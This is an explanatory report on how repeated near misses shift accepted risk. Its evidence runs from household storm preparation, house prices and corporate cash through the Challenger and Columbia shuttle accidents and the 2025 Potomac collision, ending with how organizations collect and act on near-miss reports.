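A single near miss from a storm may not change people's habits, but freezing rain can return several times in a few years. It often only ices the roads, though it can also cut off power and heating for long periods. In *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 533 households in five cities in central China about how often freezing rain had affected them in the past five years, how bad the worst disruption was, and what they had done to prepare.

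The study also measured "risk normalization", the feeling that repeated mild events have made freezing rain familiar and manageable. A household counted as well prepared for a power cut if it had taken at least seven of ten listed precautions, such as storing supplies.

| Events in five years | Worst disruption | High risk normalization | Well prepared for a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 1% | 22% |
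| One or two | Low | 17% | 16% |
| Three or more | Low | 75% | 12% |
| One or two | High | 0% | 42% |
| Three or more | High | 0% | 42% |

The percentages are estimates from a Bayesian network, a model in which the researchers decide which factors depend on which others and then estimate the probabilities from the survey answers. Among households with only mild disruption, repeated events were associated with a very large rise in risk normalization but only a small drop in preparation. Severe disruption mattered much more than the number of events.

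The jump from 17% to 75% partly reflects the questions. The researchers asked whether repeated mild events had made future freezing rain seem manageable, and a household with only one or two such events had less reason to agree. The drop in preparation does not have this problem, but the researchers questioned each household only once, so they could not see anyone's habits change. Families who get mild ice every winter may also live where the ice is usually mild, in which case keeping fewer supplies could be sensible.

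Cheng and colleagues also describe older research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who suffered little damage in the first shock tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks. They had some reason to expect this, although the first shock may also have weakened their houses.

Research on hurricane shopping by Bilen, Sheldon and Zhan (2026) provides more direct evidence. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, people who had been through a severe hurricane later stocked up more than people who had been through a mild one, and an earlier false alarm could reduce preparation. That reduction is close to what Dillon and Tinsley would predict, but people may instead have bought less because they had lost faith in the forecasters.

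### House prices and company cash

If people become more afraid of hurricanes, they should offer less for a house on a vulnerable coast. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused about $26.5 billion of damage in the United States, much of it in Dade County, Florida. Lee County, on the other side of the state, escaped. Hallstrom and Smith (2005), in *Market responses to hurricanes*, call this a "near-miss" and examine how it affected house prices in the parts of the county most prone to storm damage.

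They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. If prices rose by 10% in safer areas and by only 4% in areas at risk, the storm's estimated effect would be minus six percentage points. The actual estimate was a fall of about 19%.

A near miss seems to have made home buyers much more wary. Their reaction may have been reasonable, because Hurricane Andrew may have taught them how badly a strong storm could damage Florida houses, and people who learn that a hazard is more harmful than they thought should pay less to live near it.

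House prices also change for reasons unrelated to fear. For example, insurance may become more expensive after a disaster. *How Hurricanes Sweep Up Housing Markets* reports that hurricanes in Florida between 2000 and 2016 temporarily raised house prices, apparently because fewer homes were for sale. That rise doesn't show that buyers had stopped worrying about storms.

Companies near a disaster zone also became more cautious. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied 15 major hurricanes between 1989 and 2008. They compared companies headquartered in undamaged counties close to the disaster zone with companies elsewhere in the country. The nearby companies increased their cash by 1.1 percentage points of total assets, or about $15 million on average. Their cash rose for a year, then returned to its earlier level over the next. Managers also became more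 likely to mention hurricane risk in official filings.

Dessaint and Matray argue that this was an overreaction. A company in the disaster zone lost about $14 million of market value on average. Nearby companies had a 6% chance of a major hurricane, so their expected loss was 0.06 × $14 million, or $0.84 million, far less than the extra cash. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that wants to be able to cover a $14 million loss needs about $14 million whether the chance is 6% or 3%.

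The timing of the cash increases is better evidence. One hurricane did not make another more likely during the study period, so the risk had not changed. If managers had learned that they had been underestimating it, they should have kept the extra cash for much longer than two years. They built up cash after the first and second nearby hurricanes, but the third had no clear effect.

Distance mattered less than it did in the simulated villages. Companies in other hurricane-prone places also increased their cash holdings after a distant strike, as did American companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. Florida International University's *Even hurricanes that hit far away impact local housing markets* (2022) reports a short-lived effect on property values in Miami-Dade County after Hurricane Sandy, which did its worst US damage around New York and New Jersey. A homeowner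 in Miami can see that the next storm might hit Florida, whereas a player in the safe village knew that no disaster could reach it.

Professional investors may react the same way. *Saliency Bias In Mutual Fund Portfolios* reports that fund managers near a hurricane disaster zone cut their holdings in companies there more than distant managers did. The researchers found no sign that the nearby managers had better information.

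### Chief executives who grew up near disasters

Most of these reactions faded within a couple of years. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, looked for effects that last for decades. They identified the birthplaces of 1,508 chief executives of American companies and calculated the death rate from natural disasters in each executive's county of birth when the executive was between 5 and 15 years old.

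They compared executives from counties with no such deaths, executives from the worst tenth of counties, and everyone in between. For a company with $1 billion in assets, their estimates work out as follows:

| Disaster deaths in the executive's childhood county | Debt, compared with no deaths | Cash, compared with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | $33 million more | $12 million less |
| Extreme | $35 million less | $22 million more |

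More debt and less cash make a company riskier, so the moderate group ran riskier companies and the extreme group ran safer ones. Bernile and colleagues think that people who experience disasters without extreme consequences become less sensitive to the dangers of taking risks. If so, moderate disasters in childhood would have a lasting effect similar to near-miss bias.

However, the study did not measure near misses. A child in the moderate group may have been 30 miles from the flood or may have lost a parent in it. Some children will also have moved away from their birth county. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned birthplaces at random, which suggests that it does depend on where the executives were born. It remains unclear whether the executives changed their companies' risk-taking or boards that wanted more risk picked bolder people.

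### Closeness, visibility and direction

The table sorts the main findings by the direction of the response. "Visible" means people could see serious harm to others, in person or in the news.

| Study | Nearest serious harm | Visible? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Houses in the same village | Yes | More cautious, briefly |
| Hallstrom and Smith | Another county in Florida | Yes | More cautious |
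| Dessaint and Matray | Mostly nearby counties | Yes | More cautious for up to two years |
| Bernile and colleagues, extreme group | Many deaths in the home county | Probably | More cautious |
| Liang and colleagues | Another village | Yes | No increase in moving |
| Dow | The neighboring state | Partly | No clear sign of less caution |
| de Wolf and colleagues | Outside Florida | Not at home | Less worried than during the threat |
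| Cheng and colleagues, mild events | None in the household | Not at home | Much calmer, slightly less prepared |
| Bernile and colleagues, moderate group | Some deaths in the home county | Probably | Less cautious |

People generally became more cautious when they could see serious harm to others in a similar position, and calmer when they had seen little harm, as the distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses predicts. The main exception is the moderate group of chief executives, who took more risk even though people had died in their home counties. The severity of the harm may matter as well as its visibility.

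Distance from the damage probably matters less than whether people look at the victims and think they could be next. The freezing rain reached people's own homes and left many of them calm, while Hurricane Andrew did its worst damage on the other side of Florida and still lowered home prices in Lee County.

The studies also measured different things. Most of the evidence of greater caution comes from financial data, such as cash reserves and house prices, while most of the evidence of greater calm comes from questionnaires. People might say they have stopped worrying and still refuse to pay full price for a house on the beach. The hurricane shopping research is useful here because it looked at what people bought and found that they prepared less after a false alarm.

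Timing could also explain some of the disagreement. A family that watches a hurricane destroy the next town may buy flood insurance that month and let it lapse two years later. A researcher who visits in the first month would find that the near miss had made them careful, but one who visits in the third year might find no effect. In Dessaint and Matray's study, the companies' extra caution wore off in this way, but their cash returned to its earlier level, with no sign that managers then took more risk than before the storm.

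## How did repeated escapes shift accepted risk in spaceflight and aviation?

NASA's space shuttle managers had to certify before each launch that any known problems were acceptable, whereas householders and companies rarely record why they feel safe enough to carry on. The shuttle paperwork shows how much damage managers accepted from flight to flight, although it is much weaker evidence of how safe anyone felt.

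### Challenger and the O-rings

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint between booster segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table shows what happened when it did.

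| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight | Left the damage out of the readiness review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed | Reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup, then waived the rule that required one (March 1983) |
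| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Called the risk acceptable, and did not mention temperature at the headquarters review |
| April 1985 | A primary ring near the nozzle had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, but its backup held | Imposed a "launch constraint" in July, then waived it for six flights in a row |
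| January 1986 | No fix was ready | Listed the problem as closed, five days before Challenger's launch |

The original design allowed for no erosion. Thiokol calculated the 0.090-inch limit after the damage appeared, and the test at 0.095 inches left a margin of only about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the commission that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal, and this one had not. Managers blamed a weak leak test, raised the pressure used in it and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should also have doubted it for the joints between segments, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger.

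Mulloy also said he thought a launch constraint required managers to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether earlier reasons for accepting it still held. Under such a rule, each booster that returns damaged can widen the range of damage that counts as familiar. Applying the rule can therefore raise the accepted risk even if nobody feels any safer.

The earlier flights were also a poor guide to the later ones. Before launch, technicians tested whether the rings sealed by pumping air into the joint. The higher pressures they used from early 1984 tended to blow holes in the protective putty, which could let hot gas reach the rings. Only one joint between segments had shown damage in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half of all missions had damage in these joints. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause this damage.

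### Feynman and Vaughan on the same decisions

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman argued that officials had treated a warning as reassurance. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep.

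Feynman also compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The comparison slightly overstates his case, since a player knows the odds and NASA did not. Safe flights gave NASA some evidence about the risk, but not much. Feynman reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, by the engineers' estimate and almost 100% by the managers'. Because the safe record was nearly as likely under either estimate, it couldn't settle which was correct. The eroded rings were more informative, because they showed that the boosters were not working as designed.

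The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined the phrase "normalization of deviance", gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, without knowingly gambling or breaking the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. The tests and calculated limits in the table fit her account fairly well, since people who had stopped caring about safety would probably not have done that work. Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves about the engineering. On Vaughan's account, a sensible newcomer who joined in 1985 would probably have made the same decisions, because by then people at NASA considered erosion normal.

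The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'" The changed limits and waivers are documented, but the motive is the commission's inference. The damage of April 1985 also frightened some people. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. The next month, Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals. In this report's terms, Boisjoly saw a vulnerable near miss, while managers who thought the better leak test had dealt with the problem seem to have seen a resilient one. Those managers still wanted a new seal, but they were willing to fly until they had one.

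### Columbia and the foam

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam. The design rules prohibited debris from coming off the critical part of the tank, because the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter, which carried the crew, were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in April 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes engineers who said they would have had "a difficult time" clearing that flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

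Foam kept falling from the tank. In June 1983, a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joined the orbiter. NASA recorded this as an "in-flight anomaly", a problem it had to resolve before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after workers repaired the orbiter's tiles, which did nothing to prevent further foam loss. The closing documents included nothing about correcting the cause.

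The shuttle Atlantis had a much narrower escape in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate over an antenna. The commander later said that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. NASA sensibly improved the nose-cap material. The investigators had also noted that more detailed records of tile damage would make trends easier to follow, but the board found that NASA had not improved its records in this way.

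In 1990 NASA began describing foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning one for maintenance between flights. By 1992 one office called foam damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said it was not a safety issue. The following year, managers closed two cases partly because the debris was "in-family", or within past experience. Their reasoning was close to Mulloy's. The board found that every shuttle flight had suffered debris damage, so almost any strike could seem familiar.

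On October 7, 2002, a piece of bipod foam about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters and left a dent three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier bipod loss it knew about. Managers refused and instead asked the tank project to find the cause by December 5, although the next launch was due on November 10. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight too, so two shuttles would fly before the findings were due.

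At the review on October 31, the tank project's manager gave reasons to keep flying, including that foam had not yet done damage that threatened an orbiter's safety in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed. The claim about the design was false. The safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but it had counted only 61 flights, leaving out three earlier losses, and had assumed that flights without photographs had lost no foam. The board later found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of losing more bipod foam on at least one of the next two flights was 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19), compared with about 2% using the safety office's estimate.

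The managers at the review labeled the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur, which was hard to claim about the foam. But by choosing that label the managers acknowledged a danger, so the meeting looks a little like the rover experiment, in which people repeated the official risk and still drove on.

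Foam hit Columbia's left wing during its launch on January 16, 2003. Managers declined to have the crew inspect the orbiter or to request pictures of it in orbit, and it broke up during its return on February 1, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that accepting the October reasoning had made it easier to treat this strike as a maintenance matter too. It inferred from managers' decisions that they "seem" to have become conditioned over time. Several of those managers later called accepting the October reasoning a serious error.

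### A helicopter route beside a runway

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path that ran under the approach to runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), puts the collision at about 278 feet and calculates that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airplane, even if it kept to the far bank.

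Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations. In 15,214 events, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The larger figure overstates the number of strict near misses, because the radar data do not show whether the helicopter's pilot had the airliner in sight and was deliberately keeping clear of it. That is also unknown for the 85 closer events, though they left much less room for error.

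No single organization was watching all of these events.

| Who | What they had | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), air traffic branch | Radar data on how close aircraft came, and controllers' reports | Did not routinely combine the radar data to look for patterns |
| ASIAS, a data-sharing program that the FAA supports | Anonymous pilot reports and collision alerts from many airlines | Saw some risk near two bridges, but not closer to the airport |
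| PSA Airlines, which operated the jet | Its own pilots' reports and flight data | Found no heightened risk of hitting a helicopter |
| US Army | Voluntary near-miss reports, none from this area | Did not analyze flight data from its helicopters for safety |
| Pilots' and controllers' unions | A part in reviewing members' reports | Found no increased risk at this airport |

Limits in the collision-warning system were part of the problem. The system on airliners first warns pilots of nearby traffic, then instructs them to climb or descend if the danger grows. It does not give these instructions close to the ground, where the helicopter route met the approach to runway 33. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the earlier warnings. The airport's rate of climb-or-descend instructions was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, so an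 analyst who checked it would have been reassured.

But some people saw the danger before the collision. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing over a helicopter about 300 feet below, without warning from controllers, and asked for better separation. The NTSB found that air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns and that the FAA had failed to act on recommendations. The FAA also had not regularly reviewed Route 4, though its own rules required it to. It removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts about six weeks after the collision.

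The NTSB describes a "gradual normalization" of relying on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. The evidence is that many pilots exceeded an existing limit, whereas the shuttle evidence is a series of documents in which someone raises a limit and cites the last escape. On the part of Route 4 that included the collision site, 260 of 523 helicopter flights in a 13-month sample went above the permitted height at least once. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly thought that staying at or below the route's maximum height guaranteed separation from airliners. They may have got this idea from the charts, but years of uneventful flights would have given them little reason to question it.

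It is harder to say that near misses reassured the organizations, because several of them did not know about the near misses and so could not have counted them as successes. Near-miss bias is more plausible for people who did know, such as FAA officials who heard controllers' concerns and left the route open, but the NTSB's findings do not establish what those officials thought.

### Schedules, divided responsibility and missing analysis

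Managers may also accept more risk because they are in a hurry. In 2002 NASA had promised to launch an important part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which would take ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. A long delay to the flight after Atlantis's would have made NASA miss that deadline and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit.

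This pressure may help explain why managers refused to record an anomaly in October 2002. It can't explain why NASA had started calling foam a maintenance matter in 1990, more than a decade before the deadline existed, though there may have been other pressures then. According to a passage in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, schedule pressure led managers to accept substandard performance, which they justified by pointing out that earlier flights had succeeded despite similar faults. Without those escapes, managers in a hurry might have found another justification.

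The evidence about Challenger is similar but more disputed. Two NASA officials told investigators that the agency approved the 1983 waiver so that a flight the following week could go ahead. The official who signed it denied this. In Washington the pressure was to keep traffic moving, and the NTSB lists an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" among the factors that contributed to the collision.

Divided responsibility is a more serious alternative to near-miss bias as an explanation for the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. Earlier escapes they had not heard of could not have reassured them. But managers lower down did know, and they decided what to pass on. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis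 reached headquarters as a single chart. Near-miss bias at one level can leave the next level uninformed, because a manager who thinks a problem is under control has less reason to report it.

Better analysis might have prevented the launch without any change in attitudes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The night before, managers looked for a link between cold and O-ring damage, but compared only the flights that had damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights:

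| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was only about 1 in 300. The managers had left out most of their successful flights, the ones that showed that warm launches were easier on the seals.

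NASA had not properly analyzed the trend in foam losses either. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, the Columbia board adds that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it. The lack of analysis could be a separate failing caused by budget cuts or weak oversight, or it could result from near-miss bias, since people seldom order a full investigation of something they regard as routine maintenance. The documents aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require comparing managers who faced the same pressure and had the same data, when only some of them had seen earlier flights return safely, which is roughly what the experiments did.

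### Cases that people study because they ended badly

*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA center in charge of the boosters, summarizes the Rogers Commission as describing a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". The Air Current, an aviation news site, called the Washington collision "the predictable outcome of a deteriorating system". Both accidents had plenty of warnings, but investigators were looking back after the fact, so they inevitably focused on the warnings that came true. We know about Route 4 in such detail only because two aircraft collided there.

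These cases show that near misses can precede a disaster, but not how often they lead to one. The ratio of one collision to the 85 closest approaches is a misleading estimate of the odds, since the airport and the period are of interest only because of the collision. Including airports with just as many close approaches and no accident would make the odds lower than 1 in 85, perhaps by a great deal. By the NTSB's figures, 113 of the 257 airports tracked had a higher rate of climb-or-descend instructions than Washington. None of them had an air disaster on this scale in those years, and few people have asked what their managers thought about close approaches.

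Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether the same habits existed there. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA planned to use an engine. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first seen cracks. Officials then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, which made cracks "merely a maintenance problem". Others later said almost exactly the same thing about foam.

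Yet the main engines never destroyed a shuttle. Feynman reports that engineers seemed to have stopped the cracking by changing the shape and surface of the blades. If a blade had broken and killed a crew before that fix, the relaxed rule would probably now be as well known as the O-rings. To find out how dangerous such changes are, researchers would have to list relaxed limits and tolerated faults across many programs before knowing how they turned out, then count how many led to accidents, how many were fixed in time and how many never mattered.

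## What helps organizations recognize their near misses?

An organization can learn from a near miss only if somebody notices it, reports it and gets the cause fixed. NASA's shuttle engineers noticed and reported near misses for years without getting the causes fixed. An effort to improve this process might increase reporting, change managers' decisions or reduce accidents, but evidence of one effect is not evidence of the others. Researchers have mostly measured reports and judgments, because most organizations have too few serious accidents to show whether the rate has changed.

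### Stressing safety and the importance of the work

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues (2016) used anomaly reports from unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010 to study when NASA staff were more likely to report near misses. Engineers write an anomaly report when a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly. If the craft keeps working, they could easily count the day as a success, so a report about a problem that did no harm is a sign that someone took the problem seriously despite the good result.

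NASA staff reported more near misses when the safety climate was stronger, meaning that people thought the organization placed more value on safety relative to cost and schedule. They also reported more on projects of greater importance. Unlike the shuttle and airport investigations, this research did not start from a disaster and work backwards.

The number of reports depends on both how many things go wrong and how alert people are. If one team has 20 near misses and reports half of them, and another has 40 and reports a quarter, both file ten reports, though the first team is twice as alert. Important missions tend to be bigger, with more parts that can fail and more people watching them. Researchers can adjust for size and cost, but not for faults that nobody wrote down. The archive is therefore better evidence about reporting than about whether importance makes people more observant.

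Experiments avoid this problem because everyone judges the same event. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) ran three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Before making a judgment, some participants read subtle cues, called primes, that encouraged a sense of accountability, a sense that the project was significant, or an aversion to risk. These participants examined near misses more critically, in both the student and NASA groups.

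This is evidence that messages can change judgments, but not that they lead to more reports or fewer accidents. Psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known findings about subtle cues, and a slogan that works once in an experiment may have no effect after a year on the office wall. A message could also make people judge everything more harshly. To reduce near-miss bias, it has to lower people's opinion of a lucky mission more than their opinion of a trouble-free one.

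Evidence from other workplaces suggests that safety climate may be a less reliable remedy than the NASA archive implies. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of operating-room nurses in China, found that nurses who had reported near misses rated their hospital's safety climate higher. But the link disappeared, and in one analysis reversed, once the researchers adjusted for related factors such as whether nurses felt able to speak up. These factors overlap so much that the survey can't separate their effects. Nurses with safety training also reported more, but that link disappeared after adjustment too.

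A better safety climate may not reduce accidents either. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (2011), a study of US naval aviation, found only a weak relationship between safety climate and safety performance. Serious mishaps are rare and partly due to luck, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect.

### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) measured accidents in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), they examined the safety data of 64 US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a statistical model to compare each airline with its own record at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as better training at one of them.

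Airlines had fewer accidents after their own earlier accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. The researchers call these "benign", and their examples include:

- a crew member who becomes incapacitated
- a fault in the cockpit displays
- poor handling while the aircraft slows down after landing
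- congestion on the taxiway
- nuisance warnings and false alarms

This resembles the difference between vulnerable and resilient near misses, but involves real airlines and accidents. A pilot who loses the cockpit displays on a clear day can land by sight. The airline may then record a minor fault, although the same failure in cloud could have been far more serious.

Some benign events, such as traffic jams on the taxiway, may have little to do with accidents, in which case studying them would not prevent crashes. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the improvement after an airline's own accidents, since an airline that has just had an unusually unlucky year will probably have a better one next, whatever it does. That would not explain why airlines improved after accidents at other companies, and it is a weaker objection to the finding about obvious near misses unless these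 cluster in the same unlucky years.

Madsen and his co-authors recommend that airlines collect reports on more kinds of near miss and look for the causes of events the industry once considered unacceptable and now sees as normal. Their study did not test either step. It shows which experiences came before a fall in accidents, but not whether collecting reports on the near misses that airlines ignored would reduce accidents further. The number of errors also limits how many an airline can practically investigate. Madsen cites research that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have 680 flights to look into each day.

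Airlines are probably better than most organizations at recognizing near misses. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen said they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. If airlines still overlook near misses that show no obvious signs of danger, a hospital or a construction firm is unlikely to do better without help.

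### When accountability helps and when it hurts

Accountability was one of the themes in the 2014 messages, and there is other evidence that it can correct outcome bias. The Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describes how people rated Chris, the project manager whose spacecraft was saved by the sun's position. Raters who were told they would have to justify their ratings to upper management judged Chris as harshly after the near miss as others did after the failure.

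Accountability seems to affect people differently when they were in danger themselves. Researchers proposed that pilots learn from a close call by thinking about what they could have done to reduce the danger, such as "If I had checked the forecast again, I would have turned back." Thinking "I could have died" may frighten a pilot without suggesting what to change. The researchers expected pilots who answer to a supervisor to have fewer self-critical thoughts, and so to learn less.

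Pilots who were accountable to an organization were less self-critical and learned less, both in experiments with novice pilots on flight simulators and in an analysis of pilots' reports of real dangerous incidents in a NASA database.

Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Pilots who fly for an employer differ from private pilots in many ways besides having a boss, such as usually having more experience, so they may have less to learn from any one scare. An experimenter can remove that difference by deciding who is accountable, but novices in a simulator don't risk their jobs or their lives. Neither kind of evidence shows that accountable pilots go on to have more accidents.

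The two findings are compatible because the raters had to defend their opinion of somebody else, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence again, while the pilots had to defend their own conduct, which gave them a reason to find nothing wrong with it. An organization could use both findings by asking managers to explain in writing why they consider a near miss unimportant, while letting the people involved describe it to somebody who has no say over their careers.

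### How a confidential reporting system works

American aviation has a reporting system in which NASA receives the reports, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, explains that anyone may report a hazard, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The FAA promises not to use the reports, or anything it learns from them, to take action against people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, which the program excludes.

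NASA analyzes the reports for the FAA and releases many of them without names. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom that reviewed the database some years ago, counted an average of more than 130 published reports a day, while NASA was receiving about five times as many. NASA left out some reports because they were not substantial enough, but its budget also limited how many it could examine in depth. Protecting people who report can bring in more reports than staff have time to study.

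Even when a regulator promises to protect pilots who report, some may keep quiet because they are more worried about what their chief pilot will think. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a database of aviation accidents, cites interviews by Kioulepoglou and colleagues with pilots working in Greece, who held back reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers.

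Accidents may also affect how much people report. The same paper cites Gao and colleagues, who examined voluntary reports and accidents in American commercial aviation over time. They found that data on past accidents improved predictions of later reporting, a relationship that statisticians call Granger causality. People may well become more willing to report after a crash, though the finding doesn't prove that accidents caused the reports. If so, organizations receive the fewest reports during long periods without accidents, when they have little else to learn from.

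This makes it hard to tell from the totals whether a reporting system is working. *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, relates that The New York Times found near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not say why. If reports and accidents rise in the same years, someone who compared only those two numbers might even conclude that reporting is harmful.

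The US armed forces have copied parts of the civilian approach. The Air Force Safety Center runs the Airman Safety Action Program, a website modeled on those of many airlines, where aircrew and maintenance staff can voluntarily report errors and hazards. The program protects their identities and shares what they report with other crews and commanders. Yet The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) says that reports are falling and nobody knows why. Crews may be flying less, may not see the point of reporting, or may be tired of paperwork after a flight. Only the first explanation would be harmless, and dividing the number of reports by flying hours would be an easy way to check it.

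In October 2025, CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, published a review of how the Department of Defense handles near misses. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) compared the information that military and civilian systems collect. They also spoke to 13 experts from outside the department, in industries from health care to construction, and to six from the armed forces. Those six knew the following systems:

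| System | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Army Safety Management Information System 2.0 | Army Combat Readiness Center |
| Bird-strike and hazard reports | Naval Safety Command |
| Malfunction reports for cargo and equipment dropped by parachute | Army office for aerial delivery |
| Crane and lifting database | Navy Crane Center |
| Air Force Safety Automated System | Air Force Safety Center |
| Airman Safety Action Program | Air Force Safety Center |

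Specialized reporting systems have an advantage because a crane inspector will understand a report about a slipping hook better than a general safety office would. But when a danger involves two organizations, neither may address it, as happened with the Army and the FAA near Washington's airport. Filing more reports with either one would not have brought their information together. The CNA review drew on documents and expert opinion, so it can suggest improvements but can't show that one system design prevents more accidents than another.

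### What happens after someone reports

People have less reason to report near misses if they never hear what happened next. CHIRP, a British charity that takes confidential reports from seafarers, tries to address this. According to The Maritime Executive's *Near Miss Reporting Lacking in the U.S*, CHIRP's staff remove anything that could identify the reporter and pass the report to organizations able to act on it. They often ask the reporter for more detail, and they ask the other parties for their accounts. Every three months they publish reports and findings in a magazine, so a captain can learn from a near miss on another owner's ship.

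*Learning from near misses* describes three things that can follow a near miss on a hospital ward. Staff may fix the immediate problem and carry on, they may file a report and hear nothing back, or the hospital may correct the underlying cause. Suppose a nurse notices that two drugs with similar labels are in each other's drawers and swaps them back. That protects today's patient, but if nobody asks the pharmacy to change the labels, the next nurse faces the same danger without warning.

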